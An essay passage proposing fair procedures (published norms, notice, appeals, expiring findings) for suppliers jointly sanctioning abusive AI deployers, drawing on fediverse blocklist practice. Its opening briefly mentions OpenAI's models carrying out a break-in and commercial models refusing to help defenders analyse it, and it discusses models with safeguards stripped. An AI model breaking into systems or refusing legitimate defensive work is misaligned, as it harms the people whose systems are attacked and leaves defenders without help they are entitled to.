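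Finally, a group can use sanctions to exclude people who think its norms are wrong, and sometimes those people are right. Hugging Face's staff, for example, had to use an open-weight model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, because leading commercial models refused to help. If every host had agreed not to host models without strict safeguards, it might have been harder to discover that those safeguards can also hinder defenders.

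### When can people really leave?

Defenders reply that peers have limited power because people can go elsewhere. Rozenshtein uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms *exit* (leaving an organisation) and *voice* (trying to change it). A Mastodon user who dislikes a server's decisions can move to another, and the possibility of leaving gives complaints more weight. People who dislike a blocklist can also choose a rival. IFTAS's founder told Gehl that anyone who doesn't like what it does should simply not use it.

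Rival blocklists can even weaken a dominant party. The Nexus of Privacy notes that Mastodon began to sign newcomers up to its own largest server by default, partly because they might otherwise land on a server that hadn't blocked known abusers. If most small servers started with a good list of the worst offenders, Mastodon would have less reason to send newcomers to the largest one.

The right to leave a server often protects users less than it appears to. Mastodon automatically transfers a user's followers to a new server, though not their old posts. But a user who moves after a suspension can't take the followers it has already cut off, so the right to leave helps little unless users are told about a suspension beforehand.

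Dissenters also need somewhere to go, and a refuge can disappear. Switter, a server friendly to sex workers, took in users who had left services that wouldn't accept them. It allowed advertisements that mainstream servers generally prohibited, and it grew into the third-largest Mastodon server. It closed in 2022 because its organisers thought new laws in several countries were making its position untenable.

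Fenmoor has a real exit if another host can take the service at a similar price before its current host shuts it off. Fenmoor's customers need a comparable service and a way to take their work with them. A small host that wants to stop following a shared list also needs the other hosts not to punish it for leaving. A group that blocks everyone who refuses to adopt its blocks removes the freedom Rozenshtein's defence relies on.

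Deployers' freedom to move elsewhere also weakens sanctions, because a deployer that can easily move has little reason to change. It therefore seems reasonable to require a fairer procedure when the target has more to lose. A small hub can drop a model with a short explanation if ten similar hubs remain, but two cloud companies that could together put a deployer out of business owe it much more than that.

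### Which norms count?

Even a fair procedure can enforce a bad norm. Rozenshtein separates content broadly recognised as having no legitimate value, such as child exploitation material and spam, from content that one group condemns and another defends. Lai and Roth (2024) make a similar distinction in *Online Safety and the "Great Decentralization"*. They want servers to start building shared safety tools for child sexual abuse material and spam, where people broadly agree, and would leave political content and adult sexual material to each community.

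Models with their safeguards removed belong mostly in the disputed group. Some developers regard removing refusals as legitimate research or user freedom, while others think distributing ready-made copies is reckless. They also disagree about how responsible a publisher is for what strangers later do with the model, and better test results won't settle that disagreement.

A norm has broad enough support for a joint sanction if people on both sides of the argument about openness accept it. Agreement among suppliers alone isn't enough, because they may share commercial interests. The ratings below are judgements based on published rules, laws and public arguments, which are only indirect evidence of what developers believe.

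| Norm for deployers | Who disputes it | Suitable for a joint sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't offer a model made for sexual images of children | Almost nobody in public | Yes |
| Answer documented reports of abuse | Few, though they may disagree about deadlines | Yes, with a stated deadline |
| Don't advertise a model for fraud or ransomware | Few, if there is an exception for security testing | Probably |
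| Check the output of tools that edit photos of people | Some developers, over cost and technical limits | Only for narrow, well-defined tools |
| Don't distribute a model without safeguards | Many supporters of open models | No, each party should decide alone |

The ban on sexual images of children has the best claim to general support. Hugging Face prohibits them, Lai and Roth count them among the clearest cases, and governments prosecute people who distribute them. But people who agree that nobody should make such images can still disagree about what a deployer must do to prevent them. A model built to produce them is an easy case, but a general image model may also be able to produce them, and developers differ over how much filtering or testing its publisher should do.

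A host often can't check an accusation that a model makes illegal images by asking it for one, because in many countries that could itself be a crime. The host can look at how the deployer advertises the model and whether the deployer acted on earlier reports. A joint sanction should therefore target deployers that build or promote a model to make such images, or ignore credible reports that it is used that way, instead of every deployer whose model might be misused.

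### What a fair procedure has to include

A deployer that never agreed to a norm should at least be able to find out what it is. Published rules also make spite easier to detect, because an accuser has to name the rule that the target broke. IFTAS's *Example Federation Policies* gives servers wording for suspending a service that consistently fails to moderate its members and demonstrably hosts mostly accounts that break the rules. Hachyderm deliberately keeps no list of criteria and judges each case by its effect on members. That is reasonable for one server protecting its own members, but if five suppliers did the same, Fenmoor would have to guess what each might tolerate.

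Notice gives the deployer a chance to fix the problem and lets its customers leave before they lose anything. It can also help offenders, as when Civitai's users copied its banned models before the deadline. In urgent cases, such as a model made to generate sexual images of children, a hub should remove the files first and hear objections afterwards.

The deployer also needs to know the reasons for a sanction, because otherwise it can't correct a mistake or change its conduct. European law already requires some hosts to give reasons. Other suppliers need them to make their own decisions. Threads publishes a list of the servers it blocks, but Carnegie found the list's three categories too general to help an administrator who agrees with only some of Meta's policies. Moderators interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* suggested attaching evidence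 to entries and letting subscribers filter them by category. A host could then adopt the entries for ignored abuse reports and leave out those for missing safeguards. Some evidence has to stay private to protect victims, but whoever hears an appeal should be able to see it.

Sanctions should be proportionate because they can harm bystanders. Moderators at Fosstodon, a Mastodon server, act first against individual users on other servers and may defederate from a whole server if it is a repeat source of abuse. Fenmoor's suppliers could likewise start by demanding that it close the accounts of the 40 abusive customers. If it refused, they would have a much better case for cutting off the whole company.

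An appeal should go to someone who didn't impose the sanction and doesn't gain from it. That rules out the deployer's competitors and any supplier that would be embarrassed to admit an error. Independent review answers the charge of vigilantism better than a promise to be careful. Carnegie found that most servers other than Threads have no process for appeals from servers they have blocked.

Finally, a sanction needs an end date. Carnegie notes that administrators have little time to revisit old decisions, so a block can last for years after the reason for it has gone. Hachyderm will reconsider its decisions, but normally only at the other server's request. With an end date, the sanctioning parties have to show that the harm continues before they can renew the penalty. IFTAS's founder told Gehl that anyone who advises others on "severing human connection" has a duty to advise them to reverse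 it when things change.

These requirements are stricter for some sanctioners than for others. A volunteer who blocks a server to protect 50 friends owes its operator very little procedure. Companies that coordinate to change a deployer's conduct owe the deployer all six protections, because they are claiming authority it never gave them.

Fair procedure does not settle who should make the rules. In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) criticises social media reforms that regulate how platforms use their power but ignore who governs, and proposes building collective power among users instead. The same criticism applies to peer sanctions, because Fenmoor's ten suppliers could publish clear rules, give notice and hear every appeal fairly, and still have written those rules to suit themselves. Since the best justification for a collective sanction is harm to outsiders, representatives of those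 outsiders should help write the rules, along with representatives of the deployers' ordinary customers.

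## How could a sanctioning scheme for AI deployers work, step by step?

Suppose a nonprofit called the Response Desk takes complaints about AI deployers and publishes its findings, but can't punish anyone. Its board includes victims' groups, ordinary customers of AI services, and suppliers. Nobody who competes or does business with a deployer may judge that deployer's case. The table shows how the Desk would handle a complaint against a deployer, Fenmoor, if Fenmoor never replied.

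| Day | What happens | Is anyone doing this already? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the case | The Desk publishes one norm: answer documented abuse reports within 30 days | Browser makers and some fediverse servers publish rules; AI suppliers have only their separate terms |
| 0 | A researcher files 40 unanswered reports, with evidence | In use for web certificates; untested for AI |
| 7 to 28 | The Desk sends Fenmoor three notices, a week apart | IFTAS does this with neglected servers; untested for AI |
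| 28 | The Desk publishes its finding as a machine-readable advisory | In early use on the fediverse; untested for AI |
| 28 to 42 | Each supplier studies the file and decides alone | In use on the fediverse; AI suppliers decide without a common file |
| 90 | The Desk recommends stronger measures | Single AI companies escalate; untested as a joint response |
| Any time | Fenmoor appeals to people who took no part in the finding | EU dispute bodies review single platforms' decisions; no joint forum exists for AI suppliers |
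| 208 | The finding expires unless the Desk renews it | Some email blocklist entries expire; only proposed for AI |

### The norm

The full norm requires anyone who offers an AI system to the public to give an address for abuse reports and to answer each documented report within 30 days. The answer must state what the deployer found and what, if anything, it did. Fenmoor may reply that a report is mistaken. It may also keep serving a model without safeguards, since developers disagree about whether that is wrong.

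A deployer can comply with such a narrow norm by sending two polite sentences and changing nothing, much as a chemical company could do the paperwork for Responsible Care. If that became common, the Desk could add a norm about customers who repeatedly commit fraud, but it would then have to judge conduct as well as check dates.

Fediverse organisers and developers, who already deal with disputes between independent servers, have ideas about the rest of the procedure. For *Governing Together*, Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025) held four online workshops with 24 of them and later interviewed 13 of the participants. The participants sketched ideal ways to handle a clash between two servers' rules. Most of their ideas are untried, so the workshops are evidence of what experienced moderators want rather than of what works.

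One participant suggested giving every server a short standard label, like the nutrition facts on food, showing its rules and decision-making process. A deployer's label could give its address for reports, the number of people who read them and its usual reply time. The participant also wondered why anyone should trust whoever designs the label, since the choice of headings implies a view of good governance.

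### Evidence and time to answer

The researcher's file must contain the original reports, proof that they reached Fenmoor, and enough of the harmful messages to show what each report was about. Proof of delivery rules out the excuse that Fenmoor never saw the reports. Workshop participants pointed out that accusations under #FediBlock may come without evidence. They wanted the main facts of a case, other moderators' views of it, and an indication of whether the harm came from one person or a whole community.

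Publishing everything would expose victims. The participants' solution was "trust bubbles", overlapping groups of servers that share more with the members they trust more. The Desk could publish a dated summary and show the full messages only to suppliers' reviewers and the appeal panel. One participant also wanted each bubble to remove members that didn't enforce its minimum rules. AI suppliers should leave out this removal rule, because pressuring others to join a boycott increases the legal risk.

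A moderator whose server makes decisions democratically told the workshops that other servers might block it for being slow, and wanted a way to tell them it was working on a report. Fenmoor could similarly get one 14-day extension by naming a person who is going through the backlog. Another participant wanted servers to be able to stay in touch while blocking each other, if the dispute was over policy and not harassment. The Desk should stay in contact with Fenmoor because their dispute is also over policy.

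All this takes staff. If each complaint took the dozen hours that one fediverse administrator reported spending on an accusation, 100 complaints a year would take 1,200 hours, or most of a full-time job. Money for such work is hard to find. IFTAS closed most of its services in 2025 for lack of funding, and Fediverse Report wondered whether any other organisation would take over as a centre for shared moderation. AI suppliers could afford to pay, but a Desk funded by two cloud companies would find it awkward to rule against their best customers.

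### Fenmoor under another name

Fenmoor could most easily escape sanctions by returning as Larkmere, with a new website and the same six people. Moderators are familiar with this tactic. IFTAS (2026) warned them about one persistent actor after seeing more than 50 of its accounts in a single day.

| Identifier | Who can see it | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade name, website, hub accounts | Everyone | An afternoon |
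| Key for signing models | Anyone who downloads a signed model | A few seconds |
| Exact model files | Hubs, hosts and downloaders | A small edit |
| Registered company | Anyone, in many countries | A new registration, though the directors may be the same |
| Owner of the bank account | The bank and the payment processor | A front person or a false identity |

The bank account is the best identifier in the table, but a payment processor may not be allowed to give a customer's details to a model hub, so the Desk would usually have to work from company registers and public accounts.

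A deployer can use digital signatures to establish a stable identity. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher's software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that no file has changed since. Publishers can also sign through Sigstore, a service that, according to *Sentry* (2025), uses a login to establish who is signing and keeps a log of identities and signatures.

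Some publishers have adopted this. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that OpenSSF, the foundation behind the specification, has brought signing to Google's hub, Kaggle. Hosts have done less. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing signatures when a host downloads a model is still manual.

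Signing won't expose Larkmere, though. The specification accepts bare keys and certificates that publishers issue to themselves, so a signature may show only that one key signed two models, without naming any person or company. Larkmere could also make a new key or sign nothing. Signatures are more useful to a careful deployer, which can use them to show that a harmful altered copy isn't the model it released.

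A better defence is to make a new name worth less than an old one. A workshop participant called this a "ladder of engagement", on which an unknown server starts with limited access and earns more. AI Horde already makes new operators build up a record before it trusts them. If hosts limited new deployers to 400 customers for their first 60 days, Fenmoor would lose nine-tenths of its 4,000 customers for that period by changing its name. Honest newcomers would face the same limit, which is a good reason to keep the period short.

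### A finding that the Desk can withdraw

On day 28 the Desk publishes its finding in a format that suppliers' software can read. One example of such a format is FIRES, the protocol for moderation advice that Mastodon is adopting. A FIRES entry names a server or account, suggests a policy (*accept*, *filter*, *reject* or *drop*) and can carry labels that give the reasons. NLnet, which funded the work, describes common vocabularies for these labels as one of the project's two main ideas. With shared labels, a subscriber could follow entries about harassment and ignore those about spam.

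The publisher can later change an entry. Draft documentation for FediBlockHole, the program that applies shared blocklists to Mastodon servers, distinguishes four kinds of change:

- An *advisory* gives information and blocks nothing.
- A *recommendation* suggests a policy.
- A *retraction* withdraws the publisher's earlier advice.
- A *tombstone* tidies up an old record.

The subscriber's software downloads the whole dataset once and after that downloads only the changes. The Desk would first issue an advisory that Fenmoor has left 40 documented reports unanswered for more than 30 days, and would turn it into a recommendation on day 90 if nothing had changed.

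FIRES is new. On 28 March, a developer, oli (2026), announced a server running it, and IFTAS now links to FIRES versions of its lists where they are available. The protocol would need new types of entry for AI deployers, because its existing types cover servers and accounts, not companies or model files.

FediMod's own description of the protocol, *FIRES*, says that it isn't designed for creating denylists and that moderators should always have the final say. In *FIRES allows for advisories against Fediverse actors, as well*, oli explains that even *drop* is only a suggestion, which a server's software can show to a moderator or accept automatically.

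Administrators may end up choosing the automatic option. Two days after oli's announcement, *FIRES Integration* (sgrigson, 2026) proposed adding FIRES to FediBlockHole. In that draft, *drop* and *reject* both become suspensions. The documentation suggests saving the combined list to a file and reviewing it before applying it, but busy administrators could easily skip this. The workshop participants expected trouble getting small servers to adopt any new tool, and wanted new functions added to software that moderators already use. That would make it easy to follow the Desk's findings, even without checking them.

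A retraction does not always lift a block. In the draft, FediBlockHole deletes a block after a retraction only if the administrator has enabled this. It marks each block with the dataset that caused it and keeps the block if any other source still recommends it. This sensibly prevents one publisher from cancelling another's judgement. But if a third party had copied the Desk's finding into its own list, Fenmoor could stay blocked after the Desk withdrew the original.

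### Separate decisions, counted properly

During the two weeks after the finding, a supplier can do nothing, demand that Fenmoor close the 40 abusive customers' accounts, stop Fenmoor from adding customers, or give notice that it will end service. Suppliers don't tell one another their plans, since that could look like an agreement. The Desk lists each decision after it takes effect, with the evidence the supplier relied on.

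Small suppliers with nobody to study the file may prefer to act only when enough others have. FediBlockHole offers a threshold for this, but it counts each dataset as a separate source. If an administrator set the threshold at two and subscribed to both IFTAS's list of abandoned servers and its Omnibus file, which includes that list, FediBlockHole would count IFTAS's single judgement of a server on the first list twice and add that server to the combined blocklist.

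The Desk could count more carefully by grouping decisions that depend on one another. It would treat two decisions as one if one supplier copied the other, if the same company owns both, or if both relied on the same evidence without checking it. For example, imagine that five suppliers act against Fenmoor:

- One cloud company contacted three of the victims.
- A model hub forwarded a fresh abuse report to Fenmoor and got no reply.
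- The other hub copied the first.
- The payment processor examined fraud complaints it had received itself.
- The routing service belongs to the same owner as the processor.

These five refusals reflect only three independent judgements, so a small host that waits for three would now act, but one that waits for four would not. Nobody seems to apply a rule like this automatically, although Seirdy raised Tier-0's threshold by hand to account for copying. The rule also depends on suppliers honestly reporting what they checked.

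Independence matters in judging whether Fenmoor broke the norm, but whether the sanction hurts depends on all five refusals and on how much each supplier controls. In the illustrative model of ten equal suppliers, five cut-offs were enough to make Fenmoor comply, and they would be enough even if two of the five were copies.

If suppliers end service after day 90, they should give Fenmoor's customers 14 days to leave, so that the novelists can save their work. The appeal panel decides within ten days. Fenmoor can end the finding early by answering the backlog and then meeting the deadline for 60 days, after which the Desk issues a retraction. The Desk keeps the history for two years, and a second offence in that time goes straight to a recommendation. Suppliers that reached their own conclusions about Fenmoor may stick to them.

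### When AI agents make the deals

Fenmoor might deal with its suppliers through an AI agent. That agent could rent machines from a cloud company's sales agent overnight, before any employee had read the Desk's finding. The sales agent would need to find out which company the other agent works for, check that company against the Desk's findings, and then refuse, accept a small order paid in advance, or pass the request to a person.

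The finding has to apply to Fenmoor rather than to a particular agent, because a new agent costs almost nothing. Reid and colleagues recount that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each.

Parts of the necessary system already exist. Reid and colleagues describe technical standards for credentials that strangers can verify, and Web Bot Auth, which an agent can use to identify itself to websites. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase.

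The scheme mainly lacks a widely trusted organisation to issue the credentials. Let's Encrypt filled that role for websites by giving out free certificates automatically, but nobody has done the same for agents. It is also hard to tell those who check a credential that it is no longer valid when no central provider stays in contact with them. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

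Registries that rate agents are at an earlier stage. MIT's Project NANDA is building one in which many institutions list agents with signals such as accuracy and number of incidents. Agents supply these signals about one another, so a group of them could inflate one agent's score or ruin another's. Language models that summarise such reports also tend to give praise too much weight. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no reputation system in use that resisted both fake identities and this bias. The Desk's findings should therefore come from people who have examined evidence, and a registry should only help agents look up those findings.

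Mistakes would spread faster here, since a hundred companies' agents could refuse to deal with Fenmoor within a minute of a wrong finding. A cloud company could limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any refusal that affects an existing customer.

### Three stress tests

The scheme mostly still works when a competitor files false reports. Suppose a rival of the tutoring application invents five reports of dangerous advice and sends them under five names. The company only has to reply that it investigated and couldn't reproduce the answers, because the norm requires a reply whether or not the report is true. The rival might then send 5,000 reports, hoping the company misses the deadline. To prevent this, the Desk should accept one reply to a batch of near-identical reports and set aside reports from people who won't identify themselves to it in confidence.

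The scheme is weakest in its urgent route, in which a hub removes a model before hearing objections. A convincing fake report that a model exists to make sexual images of children could take an innocent deployer offline for days, and a retraction might not reach everyone who had copied the accusation.

The scheme fails when a deployer is too large for its suppliers to lose. If Fenmoor were instead a developer whose models half of the ten suppliers resell, the Desk could still collect the reports and publish a finding, but a supplier that acted would probably lose more than it could gain, and the rest would wait. They would probably respond as Mastodon.social did when it refused to block Threads. Browser makers removed Symantec despite its size, but they didn't depend on it for income, and its customers had months to switch to other certificate authorities. Suppliers might do the same to a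 leading developer if their customers could easily switch to a rival's model. Otherwise the finding would be useful mainly to regulators, journalists and corporate buyers.

The scheme also fails to recall a model that people have already copied widely. Suppose both hubs delist Fenmoor's model after 10,000 downloads. Other hubs could use shared hashes to recognise only exact copies, and people who run models on their own computers typically use a *quantised* version, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. Whoever converts the model can sign the result, but that signature doesn't prove which original it came from.

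In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether outsiders could establish the link by repeating the conversion. None of the 198 repositories they examined, which were among the most downloaded for quantised models on Hugging Face, recorded everything needed to do so. In a trial on four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on one common type of processor.

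This is encouraging for anyone who wants to prove that a converted copy is faithful. It is much less useful to a hub trying to recognise a disguised copy of Fenmoor's model, because a failed match could mean a missing setting, a deliberate edit or an unrelated model.

The scheme can still reach anyone who offers a copy to the public, because they have the same duty to answer abuse reports and the Desk can open a new file on them. But a fraudster who runs a private copy at home offers no service, has no address for abuse reports, and needs nothing from the ten suppliers.
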